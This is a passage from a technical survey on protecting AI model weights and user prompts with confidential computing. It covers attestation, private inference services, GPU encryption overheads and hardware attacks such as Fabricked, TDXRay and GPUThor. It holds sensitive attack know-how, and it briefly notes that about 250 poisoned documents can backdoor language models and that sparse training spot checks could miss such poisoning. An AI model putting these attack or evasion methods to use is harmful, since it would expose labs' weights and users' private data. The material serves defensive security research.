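To prove that release c is in the log, the log's operator supplies H(d) and H(H(a) || H(b)), and the user's device recalculates the root. With a million entries, the proof needs only 20 hashes. Changing an old entry changes the root, so someone who kept an earlier root can demand proof that entries have only been added since then. A dishonest operator could still show different roots to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive.

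### Apple, Google and Meta

Three large companies already send private requests from phones to attested servers:

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Apple's own chips, and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud | Google TPUs | NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Public log | Every production build | Hashes of the server programs | Hashes of programs, models and system prompts |
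| Open to inspection | All binaries | Code and binaries for hired auditors; wider access planned in November 2025 | Binaries for eligible researchers; models and system prompts stay private |

When Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, it promised to publish every production build. Apple devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software (Apple, quoted in Willison, 2024). In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs with TDX.

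Apple's new design addresses two weaknesses of ordinary attestation. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a thief with one vendor's key couldn't forge it. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of its fleet's hardware, which should expose a genuine machine in an attacker's building. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer, so the announcement alone doesn't show that all of them are working.

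According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a phone that uses the service checks only the front-end server. Each server then checks the next, through to the TPUs, against reference values internal to Google. Google describes its hardened TPU platform as comparable to a typical TEE. The paper describes this protection for Google's own service, so a lab that rents TPUs can't assume it gets the same.

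*OpenPcc* (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly verify Google's promises, because the service is closed-source and offers no binary to inspect. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the front-end server's source code and the design of the log. Its review is useful evidence about what the firm saw, but users can't repeat it. In November 2025, Google was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

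Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) is the most detailed published account of what a phone checks. According to Meta, the phone compares the server's measurements with a log kept by Cloudflare. Log entries for the CVM's image expire after weeks, and those for models expire after months. The log is a simple list with no Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to alter it.

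Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* noted this reliance on one honest party. It rated two other findings high severity: outsiders couldn't reproduce the CVM image, and the servers running the models didn't verify their GPUs' attestation. Meta's updated paper describes shutting down the CVM if a GPU check fails, so Meta appears to have fixed the second problem. NCC Group's review (2025) concluded that full verifiability would require every file to be open-source and covered by attestation.

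Outsiders can't inspect Meta's models, but because the hashes are logged, Meta can't secretly switch one user to an unlisted model. A court that later obtained the weights could also compare them with the log.

All three services use attestation mainly to keep requests private. To prove to someone else that a particular model wrote a particular sentence, a user would also need a signed record, because an encrypted session does not provide that proof.

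### What frontier labs have published

Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference but has not released a service based on it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) separates two goals, keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret, and a provider can pursue either one alone. The paper recommends, but does not require, letting customers confirm that the software is the real inference system and trace where it sends their data. Without this, customers have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. For models with dangerous capabilities, the paper suggests encrypting the weights from the start of training so that even the lab can't read them directly.

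*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, found no documented confidential inference service from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock also did not offer attested inference through their APIs, although both companies rent out the hardware needed for it. The survey estimates that providers could offer attested inference within two to three years if a regulator required it. Smaller labs have moved sooner. For example, Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product that runs models in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and uses Intel's attestation service.

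### Weights that leave the lab

Some customers want to run a lab's model on their own infrastructure, where the lab can't enforce its contract by technical means. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest for these cases in September 2026. The lab signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until a key broker has checked that the customer's machine meets them. The process resembles the lab's own key release, but the manifest gives the conditions a shared format. The weights can run on any machine that meets the conditions, unlike weights locked to one chip's PUF.

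The lab can withdraw access later, which stops further releases of the key but can't erase a copy someone has already taken from memory.

The standard is still a developer preview, and its public demonstration shows little about real hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the public suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. A lab would have to repeat that test on the machine it planned to use. OPAQUE also acknowledges that a valid signature can't show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the chip.

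### From training data to weights

Attestation can also cover how a model came to exist. For training, Chantasantitam and colleagues put hashes of the model's architecture, the data, the settings, the tokenizer and the finished weights in one report. The data is the hard part, because large datasets don't fit in protected memory. They stay on a disk that the operator controls, and the training program reads the records in random order. An ordinary running hash would give a different result for every order, so the software multiplies the hashes instead:

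`H(data) = h(d1 || 1) × h(d2 || 2) × ... × h(dn || n)   mod q`

Here q is a large prime number, and each record d is joined to its position in the dataset. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the software requests record 3 and the operator supplies record 7, the product changes.

Reports can then form a chain. Suppose a lab fine-tunes model A on a medical dataset to make model B, tests B and then uses it to answer patients' questions. The fine-tuning report contains the hashes of A, the dataset and B. The test report contains the hashes of B and the test questions, along with the score. The record of each answer to a patient also contains the hash of B. A regulator can compare these hashes to confirm that the model answering patients is the one that got the score, although this doesn't show that B is safe.

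The chain has a gap at A if nobody attested to A's training. A hash of the dataset doesn't show whether the data is lawful or clean. In an Internet-Draft for signing training data, weights and outputs, Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. An attested training run on a dataset containing such documents would still produce a valid report.

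Measuring the data added 6% to the training time of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and at most 2.3% to the fine-tuning time of models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. These runs used a single GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across many machines to future work, so their results don't yet show that a lab could attest to the training of a frontier model.

In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) designed a system for the whole workflow, from training and fine-tuning to inference. They point out that a cloud administrator who manages the customer's containers can often open a command line inside the CVM. EnclaveX therefore attests each application separately before releasing its keys, much as Confidential AI's system does. This added about 15 milliseconds to the 1.16 seconds needed to attest the CVM and GPU.

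The benchmarks cover attestation and inference but not training. The test machine had a pre-production Intel processor, so the researchers skipped verifying its signed report and any GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise. The timings are probably a fair guide, but the tests don't show that the full chain of checks works on production hardware.

### Mathematical proofs and spot checks

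A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. Customers then don't need to trust a chip maker, but the proofs take a lot of computation. Song cites an earlier system, FlashProve, whose proving time per GPU was 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight H100s took to process the prompt. Its proofs also covered a version of the model that used whole numbers, which can give different answers from the version customers use.

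Song's own system leaves the normal service unchanged and proves only random samples of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k samples all miss it is:

`(1 − σ)^k`

With σ at one half and 105 samples, a provider that skips half of the work has a 2^−105 chance of passing, so it would almost certainly fail even with 2^64 attempts. But it could skip slightly less than half every time and still pass. Lowering σ to one tenth takes 691 samples in each of three groups, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version keeps everything secret.

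Proving training is much harder, because a run is long and each step depends on the one before. Chantasantitam and colleagues cite about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG11, an image model.

Rerunning a sample of the work takes less computation. An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can rerun a few requests on a trusted machine and compare the answers. Customers of a closed model don't have these, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a compromise in which fine-tuning and inference run at full speed on ordinary GPUs, and a CPU's TEE recomputes selected parts when a customer asks. The customer still has to trust the CPU's maker, but the GPUs need no special protection.

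In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) apply spot checks to whole training runs. The trainer records a fingerprint of the model and its data at every step, and the system replays some steps at random. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this lengthened training by at most 19%. Replaying is good at catching widespread cheating but can miss a few bad steps. If the system replays 1% of steps, a trainer who uses undeclared data in 300 steps has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, while one who uses it in ten steps has a 90% chance. Ten steps could be enough to feed in 250 poisoned documents.

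To keep overhead low, Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer. They assume the trainer can't alter the program or extract its code. This is less secure than relying on a key inside a chip, because the trainer can study the program for as long as necessary without laboratory equipment.

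## How much speed does the protection cost?

Published measurements of the slowdown from turning on GPU-CC range from almost none to training steps that took more than 40 times as long. Most of the difference comes from how often a job moves data into or out of the GPU. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at nearly full speed, but the machine has to encrypt and copy all data entering or leaving it, often one piece at a time.

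### Fast arithmetic, slow crossings

Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 with GPU-CC on and off, and the protected GPU reached 99.8% of its ordinary speed. This fits the design, because GPU-CC guards the GPU's memory with a firewall instead of encrypting it. Copying data from the CVM to the same GPU slowed much more, from 55 to 11 GB per second. In *PipeLLM*, Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured a drop from 55 to 6 GB per second on an H100.

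Programs normally hide copying time by running several copies at once while the GPU computes. With GPU-CC on, Yin and Wang found that sixteen parallel queues of 32-byte copies were no faster than one. A copy command that usually returns immediately also made the CPU wait until the copy finished. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a similar limit on the B200, where each GPU's secure session uses only one CPU core for encryption and reaches about 10 GB per second.

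### A simple model

A rough estimate needs only a few numbers:

`overhead = (bytes / protected rate + transfers × fixed delay) / ordinary step time`

The formula assumes that nothing overlaps and that an ordinary transfer would take little time. If that time isn't small, it has to be subtracted from the total.

Take a language model that writes one token, a word or part of a word, for each of eight users at every step. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3.5-9B this way on one B200, and an ordinary step took 4.51 milliseconds. The weights stay on the GPU, so only the new tokens come back, perhaps 32 bytes in all. At 10 GB per second that takes about 3 nanoseconds. But the CPU also sends the GPU about 185 commands per step, and GPU-CC adds about 12 microseconds to each:

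`185 × 12 µs = 2.22 ms`
`2.22 / 4.51 = 49%`

The measured step was 50% longer. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Asad and Grunseid also derive the figure of 185 from the measured delay. A separate test supports the explanation better. They recorded a whole step as a CUDA graph, a list of GPU work that the CPU can start with one command. Protection then made the step 4% longer, compared with 141% when the CPU sent every command separately.

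In training, GPUs that each process different data have to combine their gradients, the corrections to the model's weights, at every step. They usually pass pieces around a ring. With N GPUs and S bytes of gradients, each GPU sends:

`2 × (N − 1) / N × S`

For GPT-2 XL, S is about 6 GB, so each of four GPUs sends 9 GB. Asad and Grunseid measured 185 GB per second for this kind of exchange over ordinary NVLink and 156 GB per second with encryption (a drop of 16%, although their table gives 10%). At those speeds, encryption increases the time to send 9 GB from 49 to 58 milliseconds. If the GPUs exchange gradients in 142 batches, each GPU sends 852 messages, and an extra 11 microseconds per message adds another 9 milliseconds. If an ordinary step takes half a second, these delays make it about 4% longer.

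If the four GPUs are in separate servers, the data has to pass through the CPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit of 3 GB per second for this path, compared with 40 GB per second without protection. At that limit, the exchange takes 3 seconds instead of 0.2, and the whole step takes between six and seven times as long.

### What the Hopper studies measured

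In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran three language models on an H100 and an H200 and reported a speed loss below 7% for most requests. Handling one request at a time, the H100 lost 6.9% of its speed with Llama 3.1 8B and nothing measurable with the 70B version. But the larger model produced only 2.5 tokens per second even without protection, so a fixed delay would have been hard to detect. The wait for the first token grew by 18% to 26% with the two smaller models.

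A later H100 test found larger losses under steady traffic. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, sent ten requests per second to Mistral-7B and five to Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput, in total tokens per second, fell by 15.0% and 17.5% respectively. The paper gives 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the throughput with protection on. Those higher figures show how much extra capacity a lab would need to make up the loss.

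Protection slows a model much more when the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. Tan and colleagues served OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an 80 GB H100, so the GPU had to keep fetching the remaining weights from the CVM. Protection cut throughput by up to 88%. Their PipeLLM software kept the loss below 19.6% by predicting which data the GPU would need next and encrypting it early. A wrong prediction can waste time because every encrypted message uses the next number in a shared counter, so the software may have to re-encrypt the messages queued behind it.

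*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an H100 that switched among three small models. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. With a 40-second deadline, the GPU finished about 50% of its requests on time with protection and about 70% without it.

In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that protected training steps on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average as unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted training across several GPUs in one CVM, so they wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary compute cores. Their results are therefore not measurements of the same class of hardware as Zhu and colleagues' 7%, although the blog post *GPU Confidential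 Computing* presents them that way. Lee and colleagues checked their programs against a real protected H100, but only with one GPU, so the check provides little evidence about NVIDIA's encrypted links.

The study does show that exchanging gradients in many small batches makes the slowdown worse. By default, the GPUs exchanged GPT-2 XL's gradients in 145 batches of 44 MB. Using nine batches of 430 MB instead reduced the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to about 3 times.

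### What Blackwell changed

Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, so researchers no longer have to imitate it. The two independent studies and NVIDIA's own tests still report very different losses:

| Source | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, up to 32 requests at once | Under 1%; up to 6.5% with some longer texts |
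| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, patched software, 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | The same | 2.8–3.6% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | GPT-OSS-120B, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Two mixture-of-experts models | 25–28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, patched software, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

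A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each token. According to Yin and Wang, choosing those parts adds small transfers to every step. The 1.1% loss came from a test with so few requests that the link to the CPU was idle most of the time.

Much of the loss on a single GPU comes from the serving software, which normally prepares the next step while the last step's tokens are being copied to the CPU. With GPU-CC, the CPU has to wait for that copy to finish, and the GPU runs out of work. In Asad and Grunseid's test with 64 requests, the GPU was busy 57% of the time with GPU-CC and 74% without it.

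Letting a separate CPU thread wait for the copy fixed this. In one single-GPU test, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. That is better evidence for the fix than the table's drop from 39% to under 1%, because those two figures come from different models.

Yin and Wang tried the simpler fix of turning the overlapping off. With 128 requests at once, this sped up Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, closing 57% of the gap to an ordinary GPU. They also wrote a 30-line patch that, like Asad and Grunseid's, moves the waiting to another thread. Yin and Wang say the patch recovers up to 92% of the gap, but their figures don't support this. With 512 requests, the patch raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 on the ordinary GPU. That is 92% of ordinary speed, but it closes only about half of the gap.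 The B300 result also comes from a single set of tests that Yin and Wang couldn't repeat before they had to return the hardware.

The two teams disagree about the cause of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid attribute it to the delay on each command. Yin and Wang rule that out for their workload and trace 1.54 of the 1.56 lost seconds to 1,138 small copies. But rewriting the code that made those copies barely helped, so the copies may only have been where the program waited. Both accounts could be right for their own tests. A step for 128 users took over 20 milliseconds, which gives the CPU time to send its next commands while the GPU is still busy, whereas a step for eight users took less than 5 milliseconds.

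Asad and Grunseid also report that protection doesn't affect energy use, which holds for well-tuned software. In their unpatched test with 64 requests, protection lowered the GPU's power draw from 687 to 543 watts but cut token output so much that each token took about 29% more energy.

### How NVIDIA's figure compares

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of ordinary performance. Its own table shows losses of 2.0% to 7.5% for inputs of 1,024 tokens and 1.0% to 3.6% for inputs of 8,192, so 98% is close to the best case. These results broadly agree with Asad and Grunseid's for large models on patched software, which makes them believable, but they don't apply to unpatched software. NVIDIA says it also measured the time to the first token but leaves it out of the table. That delay grew most in the Hopper studies.

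### When a CPU is enough

A lab can avoid the link to the GPU by running a small model inside a protected CPU. Chrapek and colleagues, who had support from Intel, ran Llama 2 on Intel server processors. On one processor, protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. Splitting the model across two processors raised the loss with TDX to between 12% and 24%, partly because the processors encrypt the traffic between them. The loss on a protected H100 GPU was 4% to 8%.

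They then compared prices for Llama 2 7B. For one request at a time, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected CPU, because most of the expensive GPU sat idle. With 128 requests at once, the costs were equal. Longer inputs also favour the GPU. With four requests at once, doubling the input length turned the CPU's 86% price advantage into a 10% disadvantage.

The comparison used cloud prices from 2025 and a 7-billion-parameter model, so the break-even point will have moved. The 70B version running on two processors was too slow to meet the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly human reading speed. A protected CPU is therefore better suited to a small model with occasional users, such as one that sorts confidential documents, than to a busy chatbot.

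### What a lab can protect cheaply now

Protection slows a model least when the model fits in GPU memory, runs on patched software and writes long answers. In that case, the lab can expect to lose about 1% to 5% of throughput on Blackwell. The loss is larger for short answers because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading the prompt, and reading the prompt then takes up more of the total time. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with 256-token answers and about 1% with 2,048-token answers.

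The speed loss also depends on how the lab divides a model among GPUs. If the GPUs split each layer's calculations, they must combine their results at every layer. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, this method's loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as inputs rose from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With another model, they gave each GPU its own requests and its own share of the experts, and the loss fell from 11% to 2%. Using fewer GPUs can also help. Four B200s produced 94% as many tokens as eight and lost half as much to protection.

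Protection can slow services that often move data between the CPU and the GPU. Many of them store data from earlier parts of a conversation, called the KV cache, in CPU memory and reload it when the user returns. On a B300, protection raised the wait for the first token after such a reload from 405 to 935 milliseconds, and turning off the overlapping brought it back to 413. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang cut the time for GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 by loading through several protected sessions in parallel. They describe this as a 34-fold slowdown, but they give no time without protection, so the figure measures only the gain from better software. TDISP should make these transfers faster, but according to *CVM-Store* (2026), hardware that supports it is not yet widely available.

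Protection slows training inside one server noticeably but tolerably. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid's training steps took 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model and 13% longer for an ordinary 41-billion-parameter model. Using 8-bit numbers to speed up the arithmetic raised the slowdown to 24%, because communication took up more of each step. These models exchange intermediate results as well as gradients, which may be why they slow down more than the 4% in the worked example.

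The protection slows training most when it runs across many servers, because GPU-CC blocks the direct route between a GPU and a network card and data has to take a slower path through the CPUs. Neither Blackwell study measured this slowdown, so a lab planning a large protected training run would need to test it before committing to the hardware.

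## What can an attacker break with software alone?

The operator of a rented server controls its hypervisor, start-up firmware and management controller, and can use them to attack the lab's workload without opening the case. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA all promise to protect tenants from a malicious administrator, but AMD and Intel exclude side-channel attacks from that promise. Other software attacks require only permission to run a program on the GPU.

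### Fabricked and the table that stayed empty

AMD's server processors consist of several small dies joined by a network called Infinity Fabric, which routes each memory request to main memory or to a device. The motherboard's start-up firmware sets some of the routing rules. AMD doesn't trust this firmware, so the processor's security coprocessor must ensure the rules can't endanger a confidential virtual machine (CVM).

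*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) describes a gap in those checks. SEV-SNP uses a table in main memory to stop the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's pages. The coprocessor fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts. In the attack, malicious firmware leaves the routing rules unlocked, which lets the hypervisor divert the coprocessor's writes away from the table. SEV-SNP appears to start normally, but the table still contains whatever the hypervisor put there. The table also controls access to itself, so the hypervisor can keep changing it.

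The researchers used this access in two ways:

- **Reading a running CVM.** AMD lets the host decrypt a CVM's memory in debug mode, and the attestation report shows whether that mode is on. The attacker waits until the CVM has passed attestation, then changes the setting. The setting is encrypted, so each attempt is a coin toss, but the CVM can't detect the failures. Over 1,006 trials, the attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds.
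- **Forging a report.** The attacker copies the launch measurement of an honest CVM and assigns it to one running a different image. This worked every time.

Either attack would defeat the lab's key server, because the reports would show an approved image with debugging off. The operator could then read the weights in the CVM's memory and the session keys the CVM shares with the GPU. This follows from Gu and colleagues' finding that GPU-CC is only as secure as the CVM that controls it, though Schlüter and colleagues didn't attack a GPU.

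Schlüter and colleagues trace the attack to two faults. The coprocessor didn't check that the routing rules were locked, and its writes to main memory followed the rules for devices first, unlike requests from the ordinary CPU cores. The second fault may be in the hardware, but firmware could stop the attack by locking the rules and rechecking the memory map before SEV-SNP starts.

The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor and had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They reported the flaw (CVE-2025-54510) to AMD in August 2025, and AMD acknowledged it. They couldn't run the same experiments on Intel processors because Intel doesn't document its checks. Google reviewers had looked at malicious start-up firmware in a review of TDX and found no weakness, but they also lacked specifications and source code.

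### Reading prompts from memory accesses

TDX stops the host from reading a CVM's memory, but the two still share the CPU's caches, and the host manages the CVM's memory pages. The host can block a page and see when the CVM next tries to use it. It can also time its own access to a private address. It gets no data back, but the delay shows whether the CVM has recently used that address. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues) combines four such signals to record which 64-byte pieces of memory a CVM uses, and in what order.

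That is enough to recover text from a language model's tokenizer, which looks up each piece of a prompt in a table. The entries for "Hello" and "World" are in different places, so the order of the lookups reveals the words. An attacker first has to locate the entries by sending their own prompts. For Llama 3.2, which has 128,256 tokens, this took about six hours, and the results stayed valid until the program restarted. Once the entries were located, the attacker needed to observe each prompt only once.

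| Result from 500 prompts per test | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 | 316 |
| Full credit card details recovered from invented profiles | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| US Social Security numbers recovered from invented profiles | 90.8% | 99.8% |

For the questions, the researchers used another language model to pick out the prompt from the recovered fragments. Users would hardly notice the attack, since tokenizing a question while the attacker observed it took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 milliseconds with Gemma 3.

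Hornetz and colleagues argue that running the model on a protected GPU wouldn't help, because tokenization usually stays on the CPU. They base this on how the software works; their own tests ran everything on the CPU. The victim was a simple program using llama.cpp (a popular open-source inference library) on one virtual processor. A service that handles hundreds of prompts at once would probably be harder to observe.

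The attack exposes customers' prompts but not the lab's weights. The attacker needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public if the model is based on an open one. Weights can leak in other ways on AMD's processors, where the host can see a CVM's encrypted memory. Schlüter and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, HyperTheft and CipherSteal, that used patterns in this ciphertext to recover neural networks' weights and inputs. TDX instead returns a fixed pattern when the host tries to read the ciphertext.

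Intel excludes this kind of side channel from TDX's security guarantees and leaves the defence to software developers. Hornetz and colleagues tested a lookup table whose memory accesses look the same for every token. Lookups were 53 to 369 times slower than with an ordinary table but still took only microseconds, which is little compared with the time the model needs for a short prompt. The lab could make this change without new hardware. Attestation wouldn't reveal the attack, because the attack doesn't change the measured software.

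### GPUThor and error correction

Memory chips store bits as electric charges in tightly packed rows. Reading one row repeatedly can disturb its neighbours and flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) first showed this on a GPU, an RTX A6000 workstation card. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which can repair one wrong bit in each small group and detect two. That was enough at the time, because the attack caused only about 16 flips per gigabyte.

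*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intense access pattern. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. At that rate, some flips land in the same 16-byte group. The tested parts of memory contained 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. When a group has three flips, ECC can change the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

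They then turned ECC on, but only on the A6000, so The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) goes further than the paper when it describes all four cards as vulnerable with ECC enabled. The attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset. More seriously, an ordinary GPU program gained full control of the host computer by corrupting the tables that map the GPU's memory.

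One version of the takeover used an undetected three-bit error and worked even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU is the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. The other used detected two-bit errors, but the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop after one, long enough to attack a host with its IOMMU off.

There is no evidence that GPUThor affects data-centre GPUs in GPU-CC mode, but nobody has ruled it out. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on four data-centre cards, the A10, A30, L4 and L40, and the GPUHammer team had found none on an A100. Neither group reported testing an H100 or a Blackwell GPU, which belong to the generations that support GPU-CC. Lin and colleagues warn that newer GPUs still use ECC of similar strength, so three-bit errors would remain dangerous if someone found a way to cause them.

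GPU-CC offers limited help because its firewall controls access to memory and isn't designed to detect flipped bits. It does make the attack harder, since GPUThor has to run on the same GPU as its victim, and in GPU-CC mode that GPU is assigned to a single CVM. The attacker would probably have to get a program into the lab's own workload, for example through a malicious software package.

The researchers say a complete fix needs new hardware. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA's August 2026 notice advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, told its sites to start with shared machines that have GDDR6 memory, the type in all four vulnerable cards. Some customers can't follow the ECC advice. Lin and colleagues rented three of their cards from a cloud provider that gave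 them no way to turn ECC on.

### Signed firmware with a bug in it

NVIDIA once sold a cryptocurrency mining card, the CMP 170HX, with the same silicon as the A100 but much less computing power and only 8 or 10 GB of usable memory. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) describes how researchers removed these limits and got 64 GB and the full 200 trillion operations per second. Firmware imposed the limits, not fuses or defects on the chip. The researchers got past them through poorly protected test firmware and a bug in a module that NVIDIA had signed.

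Secure boot on that generation could check who had signed the module but couldn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in it. A restriction enforced only in firmware is therefore only as strong as the firmware. The A100 dates from 2020 and has no GPU-CC, so the result is not evidence that Hopper or Blackwell GPUs have the same flaws.

Attackers can also go through the systems around the GPU. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated how an attack on AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells tools for monitoring such infrastructure and belongs to NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025), so it has a commercial interest in the result. A demonstration also can't show how common such attacks are.

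An attacker could plausibly take over the management controller. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in management controller firmware and built nine working exploits. GPU-CC is supposed to keep weights and prompts secret even after such a takeover, but a lab that runs its model without GPU-CC lacks that protection.

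### What a repair has to change

Secure boot and DICE already provide most of the repair for an ordinary firmware bug. The vendor releases a corrected version with a higher security version number, the fuse counter can block the old release, and the new firmware gets a new attestation key. The lab's verifier then needs a certificate for that key. It also has to reject the old version, in case the vendor hasn't raised the counter or a thief has the old key.

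A broken signature check is harder to repair. AMD signs every update to its microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google disclosed in February 2025 that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check these signatures, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. The effect was similar to stealing AMD's signing key, because the processor could not distinguish AMD's code from an attacker's.

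StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, was a more ordinary bug that let the host interfere with a program inside an SEV-SNP guest on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A verifier can deal with such a bug by refusing the affected versions, as long as machines report their versions correctly. A machine running forged microcode might report a false version, so AMD had to repair the signature check itself. A verifier needs evidence that this repair was in place before the machine loaded any microcode, and it has reason to distrust keys that forged microcode could have used.

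Updates can't always restore trust. In March 2026, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power consumer chip. The key protects secrets held in fuses, which Intel can't rewrite. Nobody has shown the same attack on current server processors.

| Fault | Example | Repair | What the lab's verifier should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in firmware | Fabricked's missing lock check | New firmware | Require the corrected version |
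| Leak through memory accesses | TDXRay | New tokenizer | Approve only the new software's hash |
| Weak memory chips | GPUThor | New hardware; settings reduce the risk | Refuse affected models or unsafe settings |
| Broken signature check | AMD's microcode flaw | A new check, and new keys if the old ones may have leaked | Reject reports that don't prove the repair |
| Stolen root key | Gemini Lake | New chip | Reject the affected chips' certificates |

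### How long outdated machines keep passing

A fix protects the lab only once the lab's verifier starts rejecting machines that lack the fix, and this can take a long time. Unmitigated Risk cites SGX.Fail, a 2022 study of Intel's older enclaves, which found that vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed their flaws. The study doesn't measure the current delay for TDX, SEV-SNP or GPU-CC.

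Part of the delay comes before a flaw is public. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August. For those 118 days, a lab that followed every public advisory had no reason to change its policy. Operators then need time to test and install updates, and verifiers often allow a grace period to avoid shutting out every customer at once.

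Verifiers also have reason to be cautious because a failed check doesn't always mean something is wrong. NVIDIA warned that some Hopper GPUs could fail attestation with certain drivers after a routine repair permanently switched off a faulty memory channel. The repair changed the GPU's measurements but created no security problem. Many organisations also struggle to check reports. In a December 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, 84% named attestation validation as a top challenge, according to Unmitigated Risk.

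The lab can move faster than a general attestation service because it writes its own policy. It could raise the minimum firmware version its key server accepts the day a fix comes out, and accept that some machines won't restart until the operator updates them. Machines already running would still have the weights in memory, so the lab would also have to make them attest again and shut down any that fail.

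## What can physical access to the server break?

A strict firmware policy doesn't protect the lab from someone who opens the server and taps the wires between the CPU and its memory. Since 2025, researchers have done this with home-made circuit boards, the cheapest costing under $50, and have forged the CPU reports that a key server relies on. The attacks exploit two weaknesses in Intel's and AMD's server processors, which always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext and can't check whether the data they read back is the latest version.

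### Ciphertext that repeats

The CPU encrypts a CVM's private memory in 16-byte blocks, roughly like this:

`C = E(K, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T`

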